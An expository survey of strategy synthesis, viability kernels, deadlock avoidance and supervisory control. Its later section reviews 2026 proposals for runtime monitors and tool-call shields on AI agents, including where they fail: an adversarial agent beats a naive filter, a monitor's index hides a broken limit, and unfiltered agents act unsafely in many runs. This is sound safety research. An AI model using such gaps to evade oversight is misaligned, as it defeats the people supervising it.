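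The agent should never move to a worse value than the best one available. In the parts example, the buyer must wait if the shop is open tomorrow, and buy A or B today if it closes tonight. The agent must also carry its strategy through. An agent that puts off the purchase every day because it could still buy tomorrow fails the test, since its strategy never succeeds.

Unlike a winning or good-enough strategy, a best-effort strategy always exists. De Giacomo and colleagues prove this by repairing an arbitrary strategy:

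1. Start with any strategy whose actions are all legal.
2. Find a history that it can reach and from which it does worse than it could.
3. From that history on, replace it with a strategy that achieves the best value there.
4. Repeat this for the other histories, and take the limit of the resulting strategies.

Later repairs cannot undo earlier ones. If a repair at some history gave the agent a guarantee, no continuation of that history needs repair. If it gave the agent only a chance of success, at least one continuation succeeds. A later repair changes the agent's actions along that continuation only from a point where the agent could have a guarantee, and it provides that guarantee. Each history therefore needs at most one repair. The agent's action at a given history can change only when that history or an earlier part of it is repaired, so the action settles after finitely many changes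 and the limit is well defined.

An algorithm can compute a best-effort strategy by solving two games on the same graph. In the first, the environment opposes the agent, and the solution gives the winning states, from which the agent can guarantee its goal. In the second, the environment cooperates, and the solution gives the states from which success is possible. The agent follows the winning strategy where it has one, follows the cooperative strategy where it has only that, and takes any legal action elsewhere.

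One example is a robot that has to build an arch from blocks next to a person who can keep taking it apart. Standard synthesis produces no strategy for this task. A best-effort robot keeps building in case the person helps or makes a mistake.

Finding a best-effort strategy takes little more computation than looking for one that guarantees the goal. Best-effort synthesis for LTLf goals is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal, like ordinary synthesis, and if any strategies guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023), the fastest of three implementations outperformed leading tools that compute only strategies that guarantee the goal.

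### Being beyond reproach

A best-effort strategy always exists because it only requires that no alternative be strictly better. A *dominant* strategy must do at least as well as every alternative against every behaviour. In their work on responsibility, De Giacomo and colleagues report a test for dominance. At every pending history the agent reaches, every action except the one it takes must lead to a losing history. The closing shop example has no dominant strategy because both A and B keep the goal within reach.

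Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness*, define dominance by comparing strategies on fixed sequences of environment moves. A dominant strategy in this sense is the same as a good-enough one, because it must succeed on every sequence where some other strategy would.

They also show that such strategies can fail when several agents follow them together. Suppose two processes must each eventually send a message. Waiting for the other to send first is a dominant strategy for each process, because it can still send its own message afterwards, and if the other never sends, the goal was out of reach anyway. But if both wait, neither sends anything. Each has the excuse that the other never sent its message, although together they could easily have succeeded. Waiting is also best-effort in the sense of De Giacomo and colleagues, because the other process might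 send its message at any moment.

This cannot happen with safety goals, because dominant strategies for them combine into one that is dominant for the whole system. For goals that require progress, Finkbeiner and Passing propose *delay-dominance*, which also compares how quickly strategies make progress. If a delay-dominant strategy takes a step without progress, every alternative must eventually do so too. This rules out endless waiting in many cases, though some realizable goals have no delay-dominant strategy.

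### Goals in tiers

Most agents must choose between securing a modest goal and trying for more, but a single goal that is either met or not met can't represent this choice. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) arranges goals in tiers, each harder than the one below and including it. At each history, an *adaptive* strategy guarantees the highest tier it can. Among the actions that keep this guarantee, it chooses one that leaves the highest possible further tier within reach. If the environment cooperates and the agent becomes able to guarantee that tier, the strategy guarantees it from then on.

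One example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. The robot should clean Office D. It would be better to clean Lab II as well, and better still to clean the lab first. The offices are always accessible, but the lab is behind gates that the building manager can close at any time, possibly with the robot inside.

A best-effort strategy for the top tier alone might send the robot straight to the lab, where it could get locked in and never clean the office. A best-effort strategy for the bottom tier alone might clean the office and stop there. The adaptive robot cleans the office first and then goes to the lab if the gates are still open. It deliberately gives up the top tier because it could have met that tier only by risking the bottom one, so for an agent with several goals, losing a goal is not always a mistake.

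An adaptive strategy always exists. The method considers each pair of tiers and finds the states in which the agent can guarantee the lower tier while keeping the higher one possible. The computation therefore grows only with the square of the number of tiers, but it remains doubly exponential in the size of each goal.

Goals don't always form such an order. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with five equally valuable rooms to visit. One path certainly leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If only rooms guaranteed in advance count, the robot should take the first path, because the second doesn't guarantee any particular room. If the number of rooms visited counts, it should take the second path, where it is sure to visit two.

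Cao and colleagues also define a version that updates the target as events unfold. Suppose that after visiting Room 2, the robot can go either to Room 3 or to both Rooms 4 and 5. A strategy that only maximises the number of rooms guaranteed at the start could take either route, because other possible events limit that number to two anyway. The updating version takes the second route and visits three rooms. In their experiments, it performed about as well as the simpler version, and sometimes better.

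### A 99% bet and a 1% bet

Dominance ignores probability. If the buyer at the closing shop is 99% sure that it will need A, buying A is the better choice, yet buying B is also best-effort. Any action that leaves some chance of success, however small, has the same value, pending.

The objection is stronger if the buyer might also need a third part, E, and the shop sells a kit for 100 that can replace either A or E. If the buyer's choice doesn't affect which part it will need, the kit is at least as good as A in every future and better if the buyer needs E, so the comparison doesn't require probabilities. But best-effort synthesis still lets the buyer choose A, because it allows for an environment where the buyer will need A if it buys A, and B if it buys the kit. In that environment, buying A succeeds and buying the kit fails.

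De Giacomo and colleagues defend considering every such rule on the grounds that the agent knows nothing about the environment beyond its specification. This is reasonable when the environment may be hostile, but when the need is already settled, though still unknown, it ignores information that the buyer has. Comparing the purchases on fixed futures, as Finkbeiner and Passing do, ranks the kit above A but doesn't decide between A and B.

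The agent can instead assign probabilities to the environment's moves and maximise its chance of success, using a model called a Markov decision process. Almagor and Kupferman offer a version of good-enough synthesis for goals with degrees of success, in which the agent maximises its expected result against a random environment. But an agent that considers only probabilities may pass up a strategy that guarantees success. Suppose a courier can either leave a parcel in a locker or wait at a door that opens with probability one half every minute. Both succeed with probability 1, but someone who wanted to stop the delivery could keep the door shut forever. Bloem and colleagues raise the same general concern, that a strategy that is optimal against a random environment need not win against a hostile one.

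The two approaches conflict less than the objection suggests. If a task must end within a fixed number of steps and every possible response has a positive probability, any strategy with the highest chance of success is best-effort. From a winning history, such a strategy must succeed with probability 1, which here means succeeding against every response. From a pending history, it must keep some chance of success. The best-effort rule therefore excludes only strategies with a lower chance of success.

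Bloem and colleagues suggest using probabilities to improve the agent's behaviour when no strategy guarantees its goal, and to choose among the options that a winning strategy leaves open. Under that rule, the buyer at the closing shop buys A if it is 99% sure it needs A, and the courier uses the locker. But the agent must still follow a guaranteed strategy whenever it has one. If the shop is also open tomorrow, a buyer that is 99% sure it needs A must wait and pay 90, even though it could buy A for 60 today.

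## From which states can an agent stay within its limits?

A strategy gives an action for every history, and there are infinitely many histories. But in many systems, the future depends only on the present state. For example, whether a car can still avoid a wall depends on its position and speed, not on the route it took. In these systems, we can sort states instead of histories. Viability theory does this for systems that must stay within certain limits forever.

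### Aubin's problem

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded viability theory. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre recount in *Viability Theory* (2011) that it began in 1976 as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became *x*′(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*)), meaning that a system in state *x* may move in any direction in the set *F*(*x*), so it can have many futures. "Necessity" became *x*(*t*) ∈ *K*, meaning that the state must always stay in a set *K* of permitted states.

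Aubin had economies and other social systems in mind. Optimal control theory picks the course of events with the best score. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) objected that this assumes a decision maker who knows enough about the future to score every course and who settles everything at the start. Viability theory requires only that the system stay within its limits at each moment. In Aubin's example, consumers share scarce goods and adjust their consumption as prices change. If they can't spend more than they earn, prices can change in a way that keeps total consumption within the supply.

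The usual way to study such a system is to pick a starting state and see what happens. Aubin and his co-authors work the other way round, from a property they want to the starting states that make it possible. Three definitions do most of the work:

- The *viability kernel* of *K* is the set of states from which at least one course of actions keeps the system in *K* forever.
- The *regulation map* gives, for each state, the actions that keep the system in the kernel. Outside the kernel there are none.
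- The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which some course of actions reaches the target in finite time without leaving *K* on the way.

In symbols, the kernel is {*x* ∈ *K* | ∃*u* ∀*t* ≥ 0: φ(*t*, *x*, *u*) ∈ *K*}, where φ(*t*, *x*, *u*) is the state the system reaches from *x* after time *t* under the controls *u*. If only the agent affects the system, every state in the kernel is winning for the goal of staying in *K*, and every other state is losing.

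### Deleting states until nothing changes

For a system with finitely many states, a short algorithm finds the kernel:

1. Start with all permitted states.
2. Delete every state that has no action leading back into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Suppose a robot drives around a building with one-way doors and must never enter the flooded cellar. It must move every minute. If it enters the yard, the gate locks behind it, and from then on it can only drive in circles there.

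| Room | Possible next rooms | What the algorithm does | Regulation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | hall | keeps it | hall |
| Hall | library, yard, stairs | keeps it | library, yard |
| Yard | yard | keeps it | yard |
| Stairs | landing | deletes it in round 2 | none |
| Landing | cellar | deletes it in round 1 | none |
| Cellar | none | excludes it from the start | none |

The first round deletes the landing, which leads only to the cellar. The second deletes the stairs, which lead only to the landing. The third changes nothing, so the kernel consists of the library, the hall and the yard. The stairs and the landing are both permitted rooms, but a robot on the stairs can no longer avoid the cellar.

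After *k* rounds, the remaining states are those from which the robot can stay out of the cellar for at least *k* more moves. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, under some technical assumptions, that these shrinking sets converge to the kernel even when there are infinitely many states. Tsiokos (2026) notes in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* that when there are finitely many states, the algorithm stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. Tsiokos also covers actions with several possible outcomes. Such an action counts only if every outcome, however unlikely, stays in the set. If the robot sometimes slides onto the stairs when it heads for the yard, the regulation map for the hall includes only the library.

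We find a capture basin by working backwards from the target, repeatedly adding permitted states that have an action leading into the set, as synthesis does for tasks that end. If the robot has to deliver a book to the library, we add only the hall. The yard is in the kernel but not in this basin, so a robot that enters the yard will stay dry forever but never deliver the book. If the target is the landing, we add the stairs, the hall and the library. The landing and the stairs are in this basin but not in the kernel, which is fine if the robot's task ends on the landing.

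Mathematicians call the kernel a *greatest fixed point* because it is the largest set that the deletion step leaves unchanged. The capture basin is a *least fixed point*, the smallest set that contains the target and that the addition step leaves unchanged. Swapping the two methods gives wrong answers. The hall is safe because the robot can go to the library, and the library is safe because the robot can go back to the hall. This circular argument is sound for staying dry, since going back and forth forever is a success. But if we looked for the library's basin by deleting rooms with no exit into the remaining set, the yard would stay in the set because it has an exit into itself, even though the robot could circle there forever without reaching the library.

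### The car and the wall

A car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A car with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 40 m here. If the car is 30 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything or broken any rule yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

The kernel contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/10. At 20 m/s, a driver more than 40 m away can take any available action for the moment. At exactly 40 m, the regulation map contains only full braking.

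Aubin described systems that keep their present controls until they reach the edge of the permitted region and only then look for new ones. A driver who did this would not brake until the car reached the wall, which is too late. The policy works only if, from every permitted state, some course stays within the region, and much of the theory is about when that is true. It isn't true for the car, which can be short of the wall but moving too fast to stop. The kernel always meets this condition, so the driver should watch for the edge of the kernel.

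If the brakes take one second to respond, the car travels another 20 m before it starts to slow, so it needs 60 m to stop and can't stop in time from 55 m. If the brakes respond at once but the controller can only make a decision once a second, the car can still stop from 55 m. It can't safely coast, though, because a second later it would be only 35 m from the wall. The delay shrinks the kernel, while infrequent decisions don't change the kernel but remove coasting from the regulation map between 40 and 60 m.

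How an analysis treats time matters for most computer-controlled machines. In *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, Mitchell (2015) points out that an analysis in discrete steps can miss violations between decisions, while a continuous one may rely on controls that no computer could carry out. Mitchell therefore recommends a mixed model, in which the machine moves continuously but the controller holds each decision until the next.

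Planning a fixed time ahead doesn't guarantee that an agent stays in the kernel. A predictive controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. If it plans only one second ahead, it can let the car coast at 50 m, because the car will still be 30 m from the wall a second later. At 30 m it still finds a plan for the next second, which is to brake. But after that second the car is 12.5 m away at 15 m/s, and no plan can keep it from hitting the wall.

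A controller is *recursively feasible* if having an acceptable plan now ensures that it will have one at the next step. Engineers usually achieve this by requiring every plan to end in a set of states from which they know the system can stay safe, such as states where the car can still stop. After one step, the rest of the old plan plus some more braking is an acceptable new plan. *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) uses the same reasoning in a theorem that if a target lies inside the kernel, its whole capture basin does too. If something can push the system off course, the old plan may no longer be acceptable, so the designer has to leave a margin.

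### When the environment also moves

So far the agent has made all the choices. Mitchell lists two other kernels for systems where it doesn't.

The *invariance kernel* is the set of states from which the system stays within its limits whatever the input. In the robot's building it contains only the yard, because the wrong inputs could take the robot from the hall or the library to the stairs. The kernel is the set to use when the designer cannot control the input. Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012) mention in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems* that engineers have used it to define a stability margin for wind turbines.

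The *discriminating kernel* contains the states from which the agent can stay within its limits despite any disturbance. Suppose the road may be wet, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 20 m/s, it needs 50 m to be sure of stopping. With 45 m left, its state is pending, because it can stop only if the road is dry. With 30 m left, its state is losing, because it can't stop even on a dry road.

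The size of this kernel can depend on whether the agent sees each disturbance before acting. Suppose a boat is in a channel 10 m wide. Each minute, a gust pushes it up to 6 m to either side, and the captain can steer up to 6 m to either side. If the captain sees the gust before steering, they can cancel it, so every position in the channel is in the kernel. If they have to steer first, a 6 m gust can put the boat ashore even when they aim for the middle, so the kernel is empty. The two cases differ only in the order of "for every gust" and "there is a steering move", as do achievability in hindsight and realizability.

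In discrete time, Mitchell has the disturbance chosen last, so that it can depend on both the state and the agent's action. This is cautious because, as with delayed information, an agent that turns out to have more information can ignore the extra.

The regulation map changes in the same way. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action *kernel-preserving* if it keeps the next state in the kernel with probability 1 whatever the disturbance. Every state in the kernel has at least one such action, so an agent that starts there and takes only kernel-preserving actions always has another one available.

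### Approximating the kernel

The formula for the car is simple, but for most systems with continuous states, a computer can only approximate the kernel. An *inner approximation* lies entirely inside the kernel, so any agent in it can stay within its limits. An *outer approximation* contains the whole kernel, so any agent outside it cannot stay within its limits.

Monnet and colleagues compute both for a car on a hilly road with a cliff at each end. The car has a weak engine, and its state consists of its position and speed. They first find small regions around the hilltops and valley bottoms where the car can certainly stay, which takes 10 seconds. They then divide the remaining states into boxes and test each box:

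- If one control brings every state in the box into the proven region without breaking a limit, they add the box to that region.
- If every control takes every state in the box to somewhere forbidden or already known to be lost, they mark the box as lost.
- Otherwise they split the box and try again, down to a fixed precision.

The calculation took 1 hour and 23 minutes for just two dimensions, and left a band of undecided states between the two regions.

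Mistaking an outer approximation for an inner one recreates the problem of the car at 30 m. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from a set of states known to be lost, which may at first contain only the unsafe states. Its one-step test checks whether an action avoids this set. The test can rule out some bad repairs, but the paper acknowledges that an action that passes can still lead to a violation later.

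An inner approximation can consist entirely of safe states and still leave the agent with no move that stays inside it. The library alone is an inner approximation of the robot's kernel, but its only door leads to the hall, so a robot allowed only moves that stay in the approximation would have none. The agent also needs a way to stay in the set or return to it from every state in it. Monnet and colleagues' method provides this, because it adds a box only after finding a control that leads back to the proven region.

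Methods that cover the state space with a grid become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Mitchell describes two faster methods for linear systems, which represent the kernel by simple shapes instead of a grid. In experiments, the computation they needed grew with roughly the square or cube of the number of dimensions. Both produce inner approximations, which are sets that lie entirely inside the true kernel.

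The more accurate of the two methods, which uses support vectors, handled a 20-dimensional model of heat flow, but in 2015 it couldn't deal with disturbances or supply the controls that keep the system safe. The other, which uses ellipsoids, could do both and handled a 12-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, though its approximations were cruder. A third method, used in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learns the sets from recorded data. A learned set can include states that don't belong or leave out states that do, so it needs a separate proof before anyone can rely on it as an inner approximation.

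### Does this work for AI agents?

Several proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. For the guarantee to hold, they need a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, a list of what each action can do to that state, and limits that one can check from the state. Physics supplies most of this for a car, but somebody has to choose it for an agent that reads files and sends emails.

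In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose RiskGate, a system that monitors agents while they run. RiskGate represents the state as a set of statistics about the agent's behaviour, such as how often it uses each tool and how differently it treats different groups of customers. The limits set how far these statistics may drift.

These limits can reveal gradual changes that checking each action separately would miss. But the state doesn't record what has happened to the world. The tool statistics cover the last 200 calls, and a call that deletes a database counts as just one of them. Marín and Chaudhary intend RiskGate to run alongside systems that check the permission for each action, so it doesn't have to catch that call by itself. Still, an agent could be in the kernel, able to keep its statistics within the limits, and yet be unable to avoid harm. Marín and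 Chaudhary also leave a model of how the statistics change over time to future work, and the kernel can't be calculated without one.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that their kernel isn't empty by giving the system a STOP action and counting every stopped state as viable, so any system with an off switch passes this test. They call the theorem deliberately weak, and treat the stronger claim, that the agent can stay within its limits without stopping, as a hypothesis. Stopping also has to be safe. Switching off the engine 30 m from the wall doesn't keep the car from hitting it, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

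RiskGate also predicts when the agent will break its limits, by fitting a straight line to a "viability index". The index is a weighted average of three margins, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first margin is −0.2, its limit is already broken, but the index is still 0.4 if the other two are at their maximum of 1. The index therefore can't reach zero until at least one margin has. Marín and Chaudhary call the resulting estimate conservative, but a warning that overestimates the time left is dangerous. A separate check on each limit partly compensates for this, but RiskGate still predicts only when the agent will reach the edge of its limits, and the agent may have left the kernel long before then.

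In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) address dead ends for robots controlled by a trained model that turns images and instructions into movements. Their method scores each possible movement partly by whether the robot could still finish its task safely afterwards. In one run, where a robot had to find an apple, the original model kept retrying a blocked move and failed, and a method that checked only the safety of the next movement ended the run early. Their method broke out of the loop and reached the apple. Across six test settings, it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's.

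This definition of a dead end depends on the model. A movement leads to a dead end if the model, carrying on as it normally does, has no chance of finishing safely. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs about 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. With only 50 m left, that driver is in a dead end, even though the car could still stop in time by braking harder. The definition is sensible if nobody can replace the driver, but it gives a different set from the viability kernel, and the set must be recalculated for each new model. The practical method only estimates these chances, and it reconsiders a movement only when an alarm goes off, so it misses any dead end that raises no alarm.

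Baheri and Wei (2026) give the most complete specification in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They describe the agent's state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to files and whether it has confirmation for a change. Some combinations of these facts count as permanently unsafe. A filter, or shield, allows only certain types of tool call in each state. They use logs of earlier runs to calculate an upper bound on the probability that an agent behind the filter reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of calls.

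The bound holds for every agent that goes through the filter, including one that is trying to cause harm. This makes it closer to an invariance kernel than to a viability kernel, because safety doesn't depend on the agent choosing well among the calls it may make. Companies can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The chosen facts and the type of call contain everything that affects what happens next.
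- The list of possible outcomes for each call is complete.
- Halting is safe from every situation that isn't already unsafe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a small file system, using 4,000 logged runs in which no harm had occurred. A simpler filter that treated unseen outcomes as impossible certified a risk of zero, but an adversary whose calls it screened caused harm every time. Their own filter, which assumes the worst about calls that the logs don't cover, prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of situation and call. In another test with seven agents, six of them built on language models, the agents were unsafe in up to 84.7% of runs without the filter and in none of the 1,050 runs with it.

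This is good evidence that the calculation works when someone has described the environment correctly. It is much weaker evidence that people can correctly describe a company's real systems, where a single call may have consequences that nobody listed. Baheri and Wei can test the first assumption on logs by checking whether earlier events help predict what a call will do. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected the gap in 4 of the 7 cases it could check. But passing the test doesn't show that the facts are sufficient, and an incomplete list of outcomes invalidates the guarantee.

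The guarantee also covers only harm, so a filter that allowed nothing except halting would satisfy it. In the tests, whether the agent could still do its job depended on the model. One mid-sized model finished its task in 3.3% of runs without the filter and 38.7% with it, because the filter blocked a premature change of permissions and the model then went back for the confirmation it had skipped. When the smallest model always chose its most likely answer, it began every run with the same forbidden call, halted safely, and never finished the task.

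## How do systems that share resources avoid getting stuck?

Programs on one computer share its memory, files and printers, and robots in one factory share its machines and floor space. Even if each has a good plan, together they can reach a state where none can finish because each is waiting for something another holds. Operating system designers faced this problem in the 1960s, and control engineers developed a more general theory of it in the 1980s.

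### Four conditions for a deadlock

In a *deadlock*, each process in a group is waiting for a resource that another process in the group holds, so none of them can ever continue. In a *livelock*, processes keep acting but can no longer complete their task. The robot that circled in the locked yard, unable to deliver its book, was in a livelock.

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that hold in every deadlock:

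- *Mutual exclusion*: each process has exclusive use of the resources it holds.
- *Wait for*: processes keep what they hold while they wait for more.
- *No preemption*: nobody can take a resource away from a process that is still using it.
- *Circular wait*: there is a closed chain of processes, each holding something that the next one wants.

One example of deadlock is a square of streets with a line of cars along each side, where the car at each corner blocks the next side. Two cars can't occupy the same space, no car gives up its space before it gets the next one, nobody can lift a car out, and each line is waiting for the next one around the square.

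The goal usually becomes unreachable before the deadlock occurs. Suppose two programs each need a file and a printer, and neither will release one before it has had the other. One program takes the file and the other takes the printer. Both are still running, because neither has asked for its second resource yet, but they can no longer both finish. Coffman and colleagues plot the progress of two such programs on a chart and mark the region from which every way forward ends in deadlock. Programs can't run backwards, so they can avoid the deadlock only by staying out of this region.

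### Prevention, detection and avoidance

*Prevention* means designing the system so that at least one of the four conditions can never hold. Mutual exclusion has to stay for some resources, since two programs can't safely update the same file at once. Coffman and colleagues describe three rules, proposed by J. W. Havender, that each remove one of the other conditions:

- A process must request everything it needs at once. This removes "wait for", but some resources then sit unused for long periods.
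- A process whose request fails must release what it holds and ask again for everything together. This removes "no preemption", and suits resources such as a processor, whose state the system can easily save and restore.
- All processes must request resources in the same fixed order. This removes "circular wait".

The last rule works because it only lets a process wait for a resource that comes later in the order than any it holds. A circular wait would therefore require a resource to come before itself, which is impossible. In the example above, if the file comes before the printer, a program that already holds the printer may not ask for the file. IBM's OS/360 operating system used a fixed order when it started jobs, although programs could still create a circular wait later by other means.

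*Detection with recovery* lets deadlocks happen and then breaks them. If each resource has only one unit, the system can draw an arrow from each resource to the resource its holder is waiting for. Given the other three conditions, a closed loop of arrows means there is a deadlock. With several identical units, a loop doesn't always mean there is a deadlock, because a process outside the loop may soon release a unit. To recover, the system can abort the deadlocked processes one at a time until the rest can continue, or search for the least disruptive set of resources to take back.

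*Avoidance* allows all four conditions for deadlock but uses advance information about what processes will need to decide whether to grant each request. Lawley and Reveliotis write in *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems* that avoidance lets more processes run at once than prevention does, though fewer than detection, and never has to stop the system to clear a deadlock.

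### The banker's algorithm

The best-known method of deadlock avoidance comes from Dijkstra's *Cooperating sequential processes* (1968). The method treats the system as a banker who lends from a fixed stock to customers with credit limits. Each process declares the most units it could ever hold at once, and must eventually finish and return them all if it can get that many. A state is *safe* if there is an order in which all the processes can finish even if each one requests its declared maximum. The system grants a request only if the resulting state is safe.

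Suppose three processes share twelve units:

| Process | Maximum claim | Holds now | May still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| P3 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The processes hold nine of the twelve units, so three are free. This is enough for P2, which may need two more. When P2 finishes, it returns everything it holds, and five units are free. P1 can then get the five more it may need. When P1 finishes, ten units are free, which is enough for P3, which may need seven more. The state is safe because all three processes can finish in the order P2, P1, P3.

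Now P3 requests one more unit. If the banker grants it, two units are free. P2 can still finish, which leaves four free, but P1 may need five more and P3 may need six more. The state would be unsafe, so the banker makes P3 wait, even though three units are free. If P1 had requested the unit instead, the banker would have granted it, because after P2 finished, the four free units would be exactly what P1 could still need. Even after P2 finishes, granting P3's request would leave only four units free, still too few for either P1 or P3 to be sure of finishing, so P3 has to wait for P1 as well.

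The search for a safe order never has to backtrack, because letting one process finish first can't hurt the others. A process that finishes returns at least as many units as it took, so the number of free units never falls during the search. Coffman and colleagues report that for a version with several types of resource, the search time grows with the square of the number of processes.

An unsafe state is not yet a deadlock. If the banker had given P3 its unit, no process would have been stuck immediately. If P1 then turned out to need only four more units instead of five, it could have finished after P2, and P3 could have finished after that. In the terms of the parts example, the banker is the agent and the processes are its environment. A safe state is winning. The unsafe state is pending, because every process can still finish if the processes request less than they might. It becomes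 losing when P1 and P3 are both waiting for more units than the banker can ever supply.

The banker starts in a better position than the buyer at the closing shop. The initial state is always safe if no single claim exceeds the total stock, because the banker can serve the processes one at a time. The only difficulty is keeping the state safe while several processes run at once.

Lawley and Reveliotis call the algorithm conservative, because a process may never need its full claim, or may need it only at a stage it has already passed. But if the algorithm has only the maximum claims to work from, it must refuse every unsafe request to rule out deadlock, since the processes could all go on to ask for their maximum. To safely grant more requests, it would need more information about what each process will do.

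### What exact avoidance costs

If every step of every process is known in advance, it is possible to calculate exactly which grants make a deadlock unavoidable, but the calculation can be much harder. Lawley and Reveliotis summarise results that E. M. Gold published in 1978 for processes that each take some resources to finish and return some afterwards. The banker's method decides safety quickly if every process returns at least as much of each resource as it takes. It also works if some processes return no more of any resource than they take. But if one process can leave the system with more of one resource and less of another, deciding whether a state is safe is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

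Gold found the same difficulty with reusable resources when a process can return some of them partway through its work but must get them back before it finishes. The amount available can then fall as well as rise during the search, so the order in which the banker serves the processes matters.

Lawley and Reveliotis proved that deciding whether all jobs can finish remains NP-complete for a type of automated factory in which each job visits machines in a fixed sequence and releases one machine as soon as it gets the next. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a factory. For each statement in the puzzle, two jobs each hold a machine, and either can move to the same free machine. Whichever job moves frees the machine it held, and the choice of job represents making the statement true or false. The job can't move back, and all the jobs in the factory can finish only if the choices solve the puzzle.

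Even a tiny system of this kind can be in an unsafe state before any deadlock exists. Suppose a corridor has three spaces in a row. One vehicle stands in the left space and has to leave at the right, another stands in the right space and has to leave at the left, and the middle is empty. Either vehicle can move, so there is no deadlock yet, but once one does, they will block each other because neither can reverse. In this model, it is easy to check whether a deadlock exists but hard in general to check whether a state is safe. Lawley and Reveliotis point out that safety is easy to decide in any factory whose structure guarantees that every unsafe state contains a deadlock.

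### Why real systems often let deadlocks happen

Few operating systems use deadlock avoidance. Course notes from the University of Virginia, whose author knows of no modern software that uses the banker's algorithm or anything like it, describe fixed rules that prevent deadlock as far more common. Where those rules aren't reliable, systems more often detect the deadlock, kill the processes and restart them. According to the notes, avoidance is rare partly because the number of processes and resources may vary, and because many programs can't calculate in advance a small maximum for the resources they will need.

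Deadlocks are often rare. Coffman and colleagues wrote in 1971 that in most systems they had been little more than an isolated debugging problem, although they expected this to change as more users shared the same files. They described designers who deliberately accepted occasional deadlocks for efficiency and kept them infrequent. They also noted that avoiding deadlock doesn't ensure good performance, because a system can be so close to deadlock that it can progress only by serving one process at a time.

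Recovery works because a deadlock is permanent only if nobody can take a resource back. Killing a process breaks the "no preemption" condition after the deadlock has formed, so a state that is losing for a banker who can only grant or refuse requests may not be losing for an operator who can also restart programs. How disruptive recovery is depends on the resource. Taking a processor away from a program disrupts it very little, but stopping a program halfway through writing a file may destroy its work. In a factory, recovery may mean moving physical objects out of each other's way, which makes avoidance more attractive.

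### Supervisory control

The banker deals only with loans, but *supervisory control*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, covers any system that moves between separate states when events occur. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, they ask when a controller can confine such a system to acceptable behaviour.

The system to be controlled is called the *plant*. A *supervisor* can disable the plant's *controllable* events, such as starting a machine, but not its *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown. It watches the events and uses the sequence so far to decide which controllable events to allow next. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) likens supervisors to parents, because they can forbid things but can't make them happen. The designer also chooses some *marked* states, in which the system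 has completed a task.

For example, a coffee machine can grind and brew in any order until it delivers a cup. The supervisor must limit it to two recipes, one with one round of grinding and two of brewing, the other with two of grinding and three of brewing. The supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button, but after the press it allows only grinding. After one round of grinding, it allows both grinding and brewing, so the machine can follow either recipe. After two rounds of grinding, it allows only brewing. If grinding were uncontrollable, no supervisor could enforce the recipes, because the machine might grind a third time.

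Safety rules are not enough. A supervisor that disabled everything it could would keep them if any supervisor could, but the coffee machine would never make coffee. The theory therefore also requires the supervised system to be *nonblocking*, which means that from every state it can reach, some path leads to a marked state. Let *L* be the set of histories the supervised system can produce, and *L*ₘ the set of those that end in a marked state. The system is nonblocking if *L* = pre(*L*ₘ), where pre(*L*ₘ) contains every history in *L*ₘ and every beginning of one. This rules out deadlocks in unmarked states and livelocks.

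The aim is to find the *most permissive* supervisor that meets these requirements, which is the one that disables an event only when it has to. If any acceptable supervisor exists, there is a single most permissive one. This is because two acceptable supervisors can be combined into a third, which allows an event if at least one of the two would have allowed the whole history up to and including that event. Every history under the combined supervisor is then possible under one of the originals. That original has a path from there to a marked state, and the combined supervisor allows the same path. The argument works for any number of supervisors, so combining all the acceptable ones gives the most permissive one.

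The words "whole history" matter because combining two safe sets of permissions door by door can be unsafe. Suppose an inner door must never open, and people can reach it only through an outer door. One guard locks only the outer door, and another locks only the inner door. Either arrangement is safe, but unlocking every door that either guard leaves unlocked would let people reach the inner door and open it.

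### When one deletion forces another

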